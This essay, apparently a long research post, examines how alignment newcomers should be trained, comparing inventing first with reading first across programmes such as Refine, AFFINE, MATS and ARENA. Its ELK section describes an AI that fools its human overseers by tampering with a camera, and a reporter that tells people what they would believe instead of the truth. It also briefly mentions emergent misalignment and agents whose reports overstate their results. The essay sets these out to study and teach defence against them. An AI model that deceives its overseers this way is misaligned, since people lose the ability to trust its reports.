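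Zollman found that groups whose members had fewer contacts with each other settled on the better method more often, but took longer. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, because researchers who held them didn't give up after one bad result. But when a group had both few contacts and strong opinions, disagreement could last so long that it did harm.

His example from real science is stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They returned to it only in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right for most ulcers.

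A newcomer who thinks before reading is similarly out of contact for a while. Going by the model, this could help the field if the newcomer later exchanges results with everyone else. The people Kulveit described never get to the reading, so they remain out of contact.

However, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that having fewer contacts helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the group is small, the data are scarce or the two methods are nearly equally good. Otherwise the researchers do better if they share everything. Alignment may well be hard in this sense, but unlike alignment researchers, the researchers in Zollman's model already know both methods and can see when one works. The model is therefore about keeping an unpopular idea alive, and it doesn't show how anyone would think of a new one.

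### What ten researchers can expect

A smaller version of the calculation about MIRI's hundred explorers shows when a choice that puts each newcomer at some disadvantage can benefit the field. It again assumes that different ideas succeed or fail independently.

Suppose ten researchers read first and each then has a 5% chance of finding a useful framework. If they don't read, they miss useful knowledge and repeat old mistakes, so suppose each has only a 2.5% chance. The table shows the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

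| Different ideas among the ten | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 40% | 22% |
| Three | 14% | 7% |
| One | 5% | 2.5% |

Suppose ten researchers would have only three distinct ideas between them if they read first, each with a 5% chance of success, but ten ideas if they invented first, each with a 2.5% chance. Inventing first would then be better for the field, because the chance that at least one idea succeeds rises from 14% to 22%. But each researcher's own chance falls by half, so reading first is better for someone who mainly wants to succeed personally.

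If people who invent first also end up with only three ideas, the field's chance falls from 14% to 7%, and the researchers are worse off too. With these numbers, the field gains only if inventing first produces more than six different ideas among the ten.

The evidence is mixed. In the design experiments, people who had seen no examples produced more kinds of ideas. But Boudreau and Lakhani's closed group produced no more approaches per active person than the open group, and Ward's participants drew familiar animals even without examples to copy. If Wentworth is right that newcomers to alignment mostly arrive with the same ideas, inventing frameworks before studying established ones would lose most of its benefit.

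The field also doesn't have to use one policy for everyone. If five of the ten read and have the same three ideas between them, and the other five invent first and come up with five different ones, the chance of at least one success is about 24%. That is slightly better than if all ten invent first, because the readers would have had only three ideas anyway. Not reading is still a bad choice for the five who do it. A funder who wants such people would have to support them long enough that a failed attempt doesn't end their careers.

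## What happened when alignment programmes tried it?

In 2022 one programme gave five people three months to develop radically new research agendas. By its organiser's count, none of them did. Other programmes have given newcomers a month to think without having to produce anything, made them attack their own plans, or assigned them to mentors. Most participants were pleased and felt they had learned a lot. No programme has compared thinking first with reading first, so these cases show more about what can go wrong than about which order works.

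### Refine

Refine was a five-person programme run by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning behind it. Most programmes relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorb their mentor's view of the problem, which makes it hard for them to find a very different approach. But newcomers who work alone get almost no feedback. Refine was meant to give newcomers feedback without a ready-made view, so its mentor was a generalist who studied how research makes progress and had no alignment agenda to pass on.

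Conjecture looked for resourceful people first, unusual ideas second and an understanding of alignment third. Two of the five participants already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to the field.

Before the programme started, the participants read five posts by researchers with different views of alignment. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone could know whether an approach to alignment works. For the other ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, its limits and what was interesting about its mistakes. If they saw a way to improve an idea, they kept working on it. Otherwise they wrote it up and started another.

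Refine therefore tested whether newcomers who know some of the existing work would come up with something very different if no specialist guided them. It didn't test what happens when people ignore that work.

Refine's organiser scored its outcome as 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before doing research.

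Refine failed to produce new frameworks, but it may well have improved participants' understanding. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although other researchers gave negative feedback, and some participants had worked in alignment before. All the participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

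The organiser blamed the recruitment, the selection and the programme itself. He had advertised mainly on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, so the applicants were too similar, and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought each participant still needed to improve in at least one important area, such as the ability to generate ideas or to cope with the difficulties of independent research.

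He now thought the programme should have begun with "a sweeping tour of the state of the art", attempts to find holes in existing models of alignment, and exercises on how a project would help. This was a change of mind, since he had set up Refine to protect newcomers from other people's assumptions. But he wanted the tour so that participants would produce worthwhile research sooner, and didn't say it would make their ideas more varied. The design experiments suggest it could make them less varied.

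Someone who had discussed Refine with the organiser thought his measure was too harsh, because even a perfectly run programme would seldom produce a completely new direction and most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. Both people also seem to have been judging very few participants. If each of five participants had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time. Even if each had a 45% chance, all five would fail about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 5 rules out only very high success rates.

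Conjecture did not plan a second group. The organiser had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself.

### Do newcomers all have the same ideas?

Refine's recruitment may not be the only reason its participants stayed close to existing work. In the summer of 2022, John Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he argues that it wouldn't work for funders to pay everyone who wants to try alignment research, the way venture capitalists back many unlikely companies, because the attempts are too similar.

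Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another model's internal workings, pointing out problems in its plans, or helping design a safer system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. Those who like theory tend to reinvent assistance games, or the related idea of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Wentworth started with a version of assistance games.

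If he is right, seven or eight out of ten newcomers from machine learning begin in the same place, so the ten have at most three or four different starting points. In the earlier calculation about ten researchers, inventing first benefited the field only if it produced more than six different ideas. But one family of ideas can contain several that succeed or fail separately, and people's first ideas may be more alike than their ideas after months of work. Newcomers from other backgrounds seem to start elsewhere, so a mixed group would have more variety.

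One newcomer who chose to explore first was Shoshannah Tekofsky, who had a PhD in modelling the behaviour of video-game players. She told Akash Wasil in an interview that someone had advised her to spend one or two years reading the existing literature, which she called "absolutely backward". Before six months of alignment studies on a grant, Tekofsky (2022), in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, wrote down what she expected from each strategy:

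| Where she might end up | If she aimed for unexplored paths | If she aimed for known paths |
|---|---|---|
| A useful new path | 10% | 1% |
| A useful path others were already on | 10% | 80% |
| A new dead end | 60% | 9% |
| A dead end others already knew | 20% | 10% |

She was willing to cut her chance of doing anything useful from 81% to 20% in return for ten times the chance of finding something both useful and new. She also valued new dead ends, since writing them up would save others from repeating them. She acknowledges that these are only her intuitions. But her reasoning depends on most of her dead ends being new. She expected only a quarter to be familiar to others, which Wentworth's account suggests was optimistic, at least for a newcomer's first idea.

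Wentworth also thinks most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. By that estimate, a beginner had little chance of succeeding in Refine's three months, however good the programme was.

His own trainees spent much of the summer looking for flaws in their plans. They practised proposing and breaking ideas, argued in teams, and spent three days responding to proposals as Wentworth or Yudkowsky would. He encouraged them to change projects when they found a serious problem, and most did so several times. By the end, he thought their project ideas were about as good as those of people three years further on.

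Wentworth describes all these estimates as highly subjective and tentative, and he published no ratings of the ideas. He was also judging people who had just practised predicting his objections, so they may have got better at alignment research, or only better at avoiding proposals he would dislike. Researchers who disagree with him could help distinguish the two by rating the trainees' early and late proposals without knowing which were which.

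Wentworth says that knowledge of a related field also speeds newcomers up, and he has seen philosophers progress unusually fast. But he estimates that his own five years of work on related problems saved him only three or four years in alignment. Someone who already has such knowledge should use it, as the successful outsiders on InnoCentive did, but acquiring it just to get better at alignment research would be slow.

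Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who had agreed to evaluate Refine's output, disputed the word "bad". He thought training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, even though nobody yet knew how to make it work. In his view, newcomers mistook it for a solution, when its various versions were "entire research topics unto themselves".

The field has since put a lot of work into these topics. Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't reliably check unaided, often with other AI systems' help) was on the programme at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, which drew more than 200 people. ARENA, a technical skills course, now teaches activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The course also covers training on human feedback, another of Wentworth's bad first ideas. ARENA's report on its eighth course (2026)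 calls this the dominant alignment method today.

That doesn't show these methods will work on a superintelligence. The organisers of the AFFINE seminar, who want more work on the foundations of alignment, say people are on course to leave the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems by default. They object that people can't easily judge work they couldn't do themselves. They also expect AI to stay better at well-defined problems than at problems nobody has yet stated properly.

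Still, a mentor who talked newcomers out of these ideas in 2022 would have steered them away from much of today's research. Wentworth complains that newcomers' ideas are alike and that they are bad. The first claim could be true without the second, and it is the one that weakens the case for inventing a framework before reading.

### Thirty people and no required output

AFFINE ran in a Czech country house from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers advertised it as a chance for promising newcomers to understand large parts of the alignment problem deeply, and said participants would concentrate on learning and debate rather than novel research. They especially wanted people who hadn't yet studied alignment in depth.

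The thirty participants were meant to read about a topic, think about it, discuss it, and then teach it to someone else. They used an app to say what they could explain, and learned mostly from one another. The organisers also brought in mentors, but thought that relying too much on a mentor discourages initiative. They hoped that having to explain an idea would make participants find new ways to think about it.

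Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and aimed for that. One participant recalls that halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on output that others could easily recognise as work. The organisers eventually found it best to say openly that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month.

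Most newcomers will still want a paper to show employers, even if they are told that output doesn't matter. This makes it harder to get them to explore freely.

A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1. In the comments AFFINE published, one participant praised the time "to wander towards and through interesting ideas". The organisers attach little importance to these ratings. They mainly wanted people to think freely. They believe they achieved this, but say they can't measure it.

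Participants could write down what the alignment problem is on the first and last days, and outside researchers could compare the two versions. This would measure understanding more directly than a rating does, but it wouldn't show whether AFFINE's method was better than another.

The next seminar will begin with the hard problems and the obvious shortcomings of existing models. Participants will then have more unscheduled time, mentors to consult, and workshops on skills such as finding flaws in a proposal.

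Like Refine's organiser, AFFINE's organisers set out to let newcomers think freely and ended up wanting a more deliberate introduction. Their change of mind is some evidence for an introduction, because they had no obvious wish to reach that conclusion. But Refine's organiser wanted an overview of existing research, while AFFINE's organisers want to start with what it can't yet handle. AFFINE's plan is closer to giving pupils the striker problem before the formula, and is less likely to make everyone copy the same solutions. Neither programme has published results from a revised version.

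### Apprentices and skills courses

MATS, the largest alignment fellowship, doesn't ask newcomers to start with their own framework. A participant in its 2021–22 pilot said the pilot was more open-ended than later versions. Fellows now usually work with an established researcher. MATS's call for autumn applicants (2026) offered ten weeks of research with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Conjecture objected in 2022 that such a programme trains people for existing agendas and so discourages completely new ones.

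When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said it had trained 446 fellows in four years and that they had co-authored more than 150 papers. It also said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, had earlier given the same percentages for alumni from before 2025, so they may not apply to the newest fellows.

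Some people who learn from a mentor go on to work independently. In an older alumni survey by MATS, several people said they had started organisations to pursue a particular research agenda. But a new organisation can work entirely within an existing framework, so this isn't a count of new frameworks. Nor is it a fair comparison with Refine, because if 10% of people found an organisation, most groups of five will contain no founders.

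ARENA teaches instruction first. In its five-week course in London, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through programming exercises in pairs. They do their final projects in the last week. The 26 people who finished the course in June 2026 rated their own skills out of 10 before and after it, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone:

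| Topic, each taught for one week | Before | After | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The classroom evidence gives little reason to have participants try this kind of material before being taught it, because they mostly need to carry out established methods. Some participants suggested reading before the session and using the session for questions, but that would still put instruction first.

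Participants said the exercises in the week on testing language models gave them less immediate feedback than earlier ones, and some wanted to know what distinguishes a strong test from a weak one. Sinha and Kapur blamed a similar lack of feedback where trying first failed, and someone inventing a framework gets even less feedback.

Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of teaching. The summer group rated its enjoyment 8.8 out of 10, compared with 9.7 for the group that ARENA taught in January and February, but the difference may partly reflect the summer group's having slept in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

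### Why these results can't show which order works

When the summer course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but ARENA points out that all six had received their offers before the course began. Two other participants had entered hiring processes as a direct result of attending. This is better evidence that the course affected careers, but it doesn't show whether the order of teaching mattered.

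The figure of 80% for MATS alumni is harder to interpret. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers. Anyone selected at that rate has a good chance of finding work in AI safety even without the programme. To estimate how much the programme helped, researchers would have to compare fellows with similar people who didn't take part, and none of these programmes has published such a comparison.

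Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place at MATS with those who narrowly missed one would show what the programme adds, but not whether fellows should have thought about alignment alone before meeting their mentors. The two groups are probably quite similar, because in MATS's 2026 analysis of its selection process, information from applications explained only about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

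In 2025, 123 people answered a MATS alumni survey. Successful alumni with close ties to the programme were more likely to reply, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Alumni credited the programme with better skills, but also with professional connections, a stronger CV and references from mentors. The last three could help someone get a job without improving their research.

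People are also unreliable judges of how much they have learned. After the ARENA course, a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low at the start, so the table probably overstates their progress.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems, but it takes a lot of people. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

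The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For Sinha and Kapur's average effect of 0.36, the trial would need about 120 people per group, or 240 in total, which is equivalent to eight seminars the size of AFFINE or two full MATS cohorts. If changing only the order has a smaller effect, as the randomised studies suggest, the trial would need even more people.

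If AFFINE had randomly assigned half of its thirty participants to think first and the other half to read first, it could have reliably detected only a g of about 1, nearly three times the classroom average of 0.36. If the true effect were 0.36, the organisers would have had about a one in six chance of detecting it, and they might have concluded that the order made no difference.

The effect on new frameworks is harder to study than the effect on understanding, because new frameworks are so rare. In the calculation about ten researchers, which uses invented figures, 5% of those who read first and 2.5% of those who invent first find a useful framework. A trial would need about 900 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, twice as many as MATS trained in its first four years. Having experts rate research proposals would require fewer people, because every participant gets a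 score, but the ratings would measure only how promising the proposals seemed.

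## How should a course or reading list be ordered?

The right order depends on the material. The evidence favours teaching established techniques directly. When others have already tried to solve a problem, newcomers should probably try it themselves before they read why earlier answers failed. It also seems sensible to have them write down their own view of the alignment problem before they study a framework, but there is little evidence for this.

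### How far the classroom results apply

In the classroom experiments, pupils worked for a short time on problems with an accepted answer that the teacher knew. Much of alignment has no accepted answer for a teacher to know, and newcomers often think about their problems for much longer than any pupil did.

Kapur and Bielaczyc's pupils spent two 55-minute lessons on the football strikers problem. Someone who thinks about alignment full-time for a month spends nearly 90 times as long. The experiments don't show that the benefit keeps growing, and it could easily stop once the learner runs out of ideas. An afternoon's attempt is much closer in length to what researchers have tested.

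The missing answer is a bigger problem, but researchers who can't say how to align a superintelligence can often explain why a particular proposal wouldn't do it. Similarly, a teacher who had never heard of the standard deviation could still explain that the range ignores all but two of a striker's seasons. Some of the benefit of comparing attempts with better answers may therefore carry over to alignment.

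### Techniques, known problems and frameworks

The classroom results apply most directly to established techniques such as the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. A teaching assistant can see whether a newcomer's probe works and explain what went wrong. For this kind of procedural knowledge, Chen and Kalyuga's review favoured instruction first, and Sinha and Kapur's found little difference. A course loses nothing by starting with a worked example, especially if it limits the time for basics, as Nanda does.

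Researchers can agree on how to use a technique before they agree on its value. For example, sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers hope will each have a clear meaning. A teacher can show newcomers how to train one, but researchers still debate whether the features reveal what they need to know.

The order should be different for known problems and the reasons earlier solutions failed. Newcomers should attempt the problems before studying those reasons, because the aim is mostly conceptual understanding, and trying first has the best record for that, at least when someone then discusses the attempts. But newcomers need to understand the situation before they can attempt a problem. If an argument has five unfamiliar parts, a teacher should explain the parts and let the newcomers work out what follows.

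Teachers can also present a disputed argument as if it were settled. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, released in 2026 for a month-long course in alignment theory, describe, for example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could lead it through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. The materials conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, which gives every option a value. A commenter who had written a post against this claim was surprised that the materials didn't mention the objection.

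One objection involves an agent that prefers £11 to £10 but has no preference between a concert ticket and either sum. It could swap £11 for the ticket and then the ticket for £10, losing a pound. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. Yet no single value for the ticket describes its preferences, because the ticket can't be worth exactly £10 and exactly £11. People still argue about how much this shows. But a newcomer might find this objection by looking for a hole in the argument for half an hour, and might never look if they learned the conclusion from a lecture.

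When the question is how to state the alignment problem, the classroom results give almost no guidance. The experiments on examples and originality are more relevant, but their results support conflicting advice, because seeing examples improved the average idea but reduced the number of different kinds. A reasonable compromise is for newcomers to spend an hour or two writing down what they think the problem is and what would count as solving it, then read about at least two conflicting frameworks and return to what they wrote. The main argument for this is that it takes little time. Even if it doesn't make anyone more original, it may help them see later which of their assumptions came from the reading.

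### What current courses do

BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so many newcomers first meet the field in the order its courses teach it. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. In each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour online discussion led by an expert. Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* explains how other groups can use the material and includes a sample announcement with instructions for students to do the readings and exercises before the discussion.

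BlueDot Impact's course assigns nearly two hours of material on why building AI safely is hard before participants reach "What future do you want?", a part of the first unit. The fifth unit ends with a part called "Break the kill chain", and participants write a one-page document in the sixth.

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a less technical course, puts "What future do you want?" near the beginning, before the units on AI progress and possible harms. This is closer to thinking first, although people can describe the future they want without any idea how to make AI safe. Participants give their own assessment of the situation at the end of the fourth of five units.

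ARENA's order suits the techniques it teaches. According to the *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, participants in the autumn 2026 course had about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. The daily programme combined short readings with structured coding exercises, and the work became more open-ended as the course went on. In the last week, participants were to replicate the results of a research paper of their choice.

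Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's previous course thought it was too short. They mostly wanted more time to review the material and organise what they had learned, rather than more content. Since comparison and consolidation seem to produce much of the benefit in classrooms, ARENA should probably take this complaint seriously even though most participants were happy with the length.

The Iliad Intensive is for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It began with 20 modules, one for each day, and about six and a half hours of learning a day. In early 2026 its organisers were still trying out different combinations of lectures, reading, discussion and exercises, according to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*

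Its opening module divides alignment into two challenges, choosing how AI systems should behave and making them behave that way. Participants then discuss ways to divide up the technical challenge, along with criticisms of them. A later module describes assistance games as a controversial way to think about the whole problem, and the day on mechanistic interpretability ends with a discussion of major criticisms of the field. This is a good way to show newcomers that frameworks are open to dispute, although they learn one way of dividing the problem before the criticism starts.

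*CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* describes the first homework in Harvard's AI safety course, which was to replicate a 2025 paper on emergent misalignment before the first lecture. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Replication is useful practice with a technique, but it starts students from the paper's question and method. They would have had to think more for themselves if the teacher had shown them the model's strange behaviour and asked for explanations before handing out the paper.

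Even lists of exercises tend to require reading first. *Alignment research exercises* contains a few dozen exercises for people who already know roughly what an introductory technical course covers. Some are open research questions, and many require reading papers before starting.

None of these outlines has newcomers propose a solution to a technical alignment problem before they read about it. A student group could easily try that order, because Landes says anyone may adapt BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and sample answers.

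### Building a proposal and breaking it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has a method that would work well for such an attempt. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a way to train an AI.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail.
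3. The builder says what they would want the trained AI to do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad AI that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story doesn't make sense, and can ask for more details.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal.

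Christiano and colleagues play the game with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a video can look good because the AI has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI must in some sense have this information, since it predicted the video correctly. The problem is to train an extra part, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

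A newcomer might suggest training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues also start with this idea. The breaker points out that training could produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. This reporter makes no mistakes in training, because what people believe in simple cases is true, but it will be wrong once the AI can fool them.

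The newcomer now needs a fix. One option is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then train the reporter on the operator's answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could discover, and the operator uses flaw 9. An observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer will give the same wrong answer, and training will correct it.

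The breaker can answer this too. Training could produce a reporter that copies an extremely careful observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would get the operator's cases right. But a more capable AI might tamper with the camera by using a physical effect in its transistors that no human knows about, and even the most careful observer would miss that.

In every row of this table the diamond has gone:

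| How the camera was fooled | Honest reporter | Copies an ordinary observer | Copies a very careful observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious tampering | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The operator uses flaw 9 | "Gone" | "Safe" | "Gone" |
| The AI uses an effect unknown to people | "Gone" | "Safe" | "Safe" |

The original proposal trains the reporter only on cases like the top row, where all three reporters agree. The repair adds cases like the middle row, which rule out the reporter that copies an ordinary observer. Only cases like the bottom row distinguish the honest reporter from the one that copies a very careful observer, and people can't supply training answers for those cases because they don't know what happened.

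The newcomer can now usefully read the report, which covers the same two rounds and then continues. Its next proposed fix is to have AI assistants teach people enough to understand such effects. Christiano and colleagues reply that this could take far more computation than training the original AI, so developers who used it couldn't keep up with those who didn't.

A newcomer may have thought of a different repair, such as rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look identical on camera. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers at random among the possibilities consistent with the video. ARC organised the article by type of proposal, with a counterexample for each, and it covers about 90% of the entries in a contest that ARC held in early 2022.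 It closely resembles the lessons studied by Loibl and her colleagues, in which teachers discussed pupils' typical solutions.

ARC received 197 proposals in the contest and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Sixteen of the winning entries it lists used the same basic idea, which was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI.

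This fits Wentworth's claim that newcomers mostly have the same ideas, but the entrants included experienced researchers, and they were responding to a detailed report that had already described the problem, several strategies and the flaws in those strategies. Their ideas might have been more varied if they had seen only the story of the diamond.

Newcomers can apparently play the game well. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, someone who had been on LessWrong for about a month was surprised to have won an award and disputed one of ARC's counterexamples. A breaker's verdict is therefore less certain than a teacher's explanation of the standard deviation, so a course needs to give newcomers the chance to dispute it.

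### What the game doesn't train

In 2023 Lauro Langosco turned the game into a solo exercise in which one person alternates between the two roles. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* calls it the only way its author knows to develop broad intuitions about which solutions are promising and what makes the problem hard. The recommendation is based on experience, and nobody seems to have compared the exercise with ordinary reading.

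The game also comes with a framework. In ARC's version, a breaker wins by describing a situation that could happen, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case because they fear a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. They therefore aren't satisfied with installing more cameras, though someone who works on AI control might reasonably think that's a good idea.

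A newcomer who plays only by ARC's rules practises thinking within this framework and may never ask whether it is the right one. So at least one round should let the breaker attack the problem itself, for example by asking whether a solution has to work in the worst case, or what it means to say that the AI "knows" the diamond has gone.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski distinguishes the game's early rounds, in which plans and objections are informal, from later, very formal ones. He suggests that this can help combine ARC's style of work, which starts from concrete proposals, with MIRI's, which focuses on clarifying confused concepts. The history of the diamond problem shows why both are needed. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand why it was so difficult. In June 2026, Friedl (2026)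 and four co-authors were still working on a formally precise statement of it. Newcomers could try to write their own statement of the problem before reading that one.

### A two-week module

The following module is an untested proposal. It takes 40 hours over two weeks and uses the diamond problem.

| Step | Hours | What participants do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 3 | Learn from worked examples how people train a model to answer questions | Good evidence for procedures |
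| Demonstration | 2 | Watch an experienced researcher build and break a proposal for a different problem | Some evidence from watching others fail |
| Attempt | 8 | Hear the story of the diamond, then write down what the problem is, make at least three proposals and try to break each one | Good evidence for a short attempt, judgement for its length |
| Exchange | 4 | Break a partner's proposals and defend their own | Mostly judgement |
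| Reading | 9 | Read the ELK report, the prize results and one text on AI control | Some evidence that an attempt helps people learn from a text, judgement for the choice of texts |
| Comparison | 6 | Match their proposals with published ones and discuss typical failures with an expert | The best-supported step |
| Revision | 6 | Rewrite their statement of the problem and explain what they changed | Judgement |
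| Check | 2 | Look for the flaw in a proposal they haven't seen | Shows whether they learned anything |

The course includes the demonstration because beginners using a logic tutor gained little from correcting faulty solutions. The demonstration uses a different problem from the one participants attempt, so that they don't just copy the researcher's proposals. Participants make their attempt without an AI model, since early access to one seems to reduce what people get out of a longer task.

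Eight hours is more than four times as long as Kapur and Bielaczyc's pupils had. Adults working on a harder problem can probably use more time, but eight hours is a guess, and it is sensible to stop early and start reading if they get stuck, as Kosoy advises. Schwartz and Martin's experiment supports reading after the attempt, because pupils who had spent their lessons inventing learned more from a worked example.

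An organiser who is short of time should still have participants compare their own proposals with the report they read. In the German experiment on variance, trying first made almost no difference without this kind of comparison, though a later study didn't find this pattern. If the module left it out, participants might spend a weekend on their proposals, read a long report and never connect the two.

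The text on AI control is there because all the other material treats the problem the way ARC does. The expert should also say that the field has more than these two frameworks, since a confident lesson can leave learners thinking there is nothing else to find, as it did for the children with the squeaking toy.

Forty hours on one problem is a lot when BlueDot's course covers the whole field in 30. As a smaller change, a course like BlueDot's could have participants spend 20 minutes of their writing time answering the unit's main question before they read, and the expert could begin the discussion with those answers. Moving the writing before the reading would probably achieve little without that discussion, because changing only the order has had small effects.

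Someone working through a reading list alone could do something similar if the list's author put a question before each text and a page of common answers and their flaws after it. The reader could also ask an AI model to act as the breaker for their own proposal. Feedback would take minutes, but the model might accept a weak proposal or reject a good one, and a beginner would find it hard to spot the mistake.

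### Does it still make sense to train people for this?

The organisers of the AFFINE seminar expect AI to stay better at well-specified problems than at problems nobody has stated properly. If they are right, courses should spend less time solving set problems and more time finding and stating new ones.

A course can't assume that AI will do the routine work and leave the inventive work to people. The organisers point to coding and technical mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but even a well-specified problem can require invention. To prove an open conjecture, for example, an AI may have to come up with a construction that no mathematician had thought of.

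Still, mathematicians state a conjecture precisely before anyone proves it, and they agree on what would count as a proof. Success on such a problem shows that an AI can find a new kind of answer, but not whether it can tell that a field is asking the wrong question. There is also no good evidence that AI is bad at this. Researchers haven't agreed on a way to score frameworks, whether written by a person or a machine, so the organisers' expectation is plausible but largely untested.

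The latest ARENA participants already seem to expect their work to change. Ways of working with coding agents were among the topics they most often wanted the course to add. They also estimated that they could have learned the interpretability material on their own in 2.4 weeks, while the two previous groups estimated 3.2 and 3.5 weeks. Better AI tutors could explain the lower estimate, but the groups also had different backgrounds, and some of the latest participants got through only about half of the interpretability week's material.

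A researcher who hands work to an AI agent gets back a report that looks good and has to find out whether it is. Newcomers therefore still need enough technique to notice when an experiment doesn't measure what the agent says it measures. Writing code quickly matters less than it did, so a course could replace some coding practice with exercises in which participants state what result would change their mind, let an agent do the work, and then try to refute its conclusion.

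This kind of judgement is useful even if AI becomes good at inventing frameworks, because people will still have to decide which ones to trust. Training newcomers to invent frameworks is riskier. If Wentworth is right that they need about five years to reach a plausibly useful idea, someone who starts at the end of 2026 will reach one around the end of 2031, when AI may already have changed the field completely.

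## How much should a mentor steer a new researcher's ideas?

If newcomers to alignment have only a few years before AI changes the field, a mentor who saves them one or two of those years is very valuable. But the mentor may also pass on a view of the problem that the newcomer never questions. In the established sciences, successful researchers often start near their mentor's research and later move some distance away, though this may not be why they succeed. Alignment mentors mostly want newcomers to think for themselves, but disagree about how much a mentor can say without discouraging this.

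### Giving a project, criticising one, or holding back

The quickest way to get a newcomer started is to give them a project. Nanda calls a good mentor "an incredible accelerator", and says that when he began supervising, he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made. He advises beginners to take their first problem from a mentor, which lets them put off learning to choose problems, a skill that is slow to learn because feedback takes so long to arrive. He says newcomers to interpretability whom he mentors in the MATS fellowship can often publish at a top conference within a few months.

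These students get little practice in choosing a problem, and they also adopt their mentor's bets about what will work. Nanda, for example, used to be very excited about completely reverse engineering AI models but now thinks this is basically doomed. He also worked on some of the many papers that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which he now calls a fad. A student who joined that work would have learned to run experiments, but might have needed Nanda to notice when to stop.

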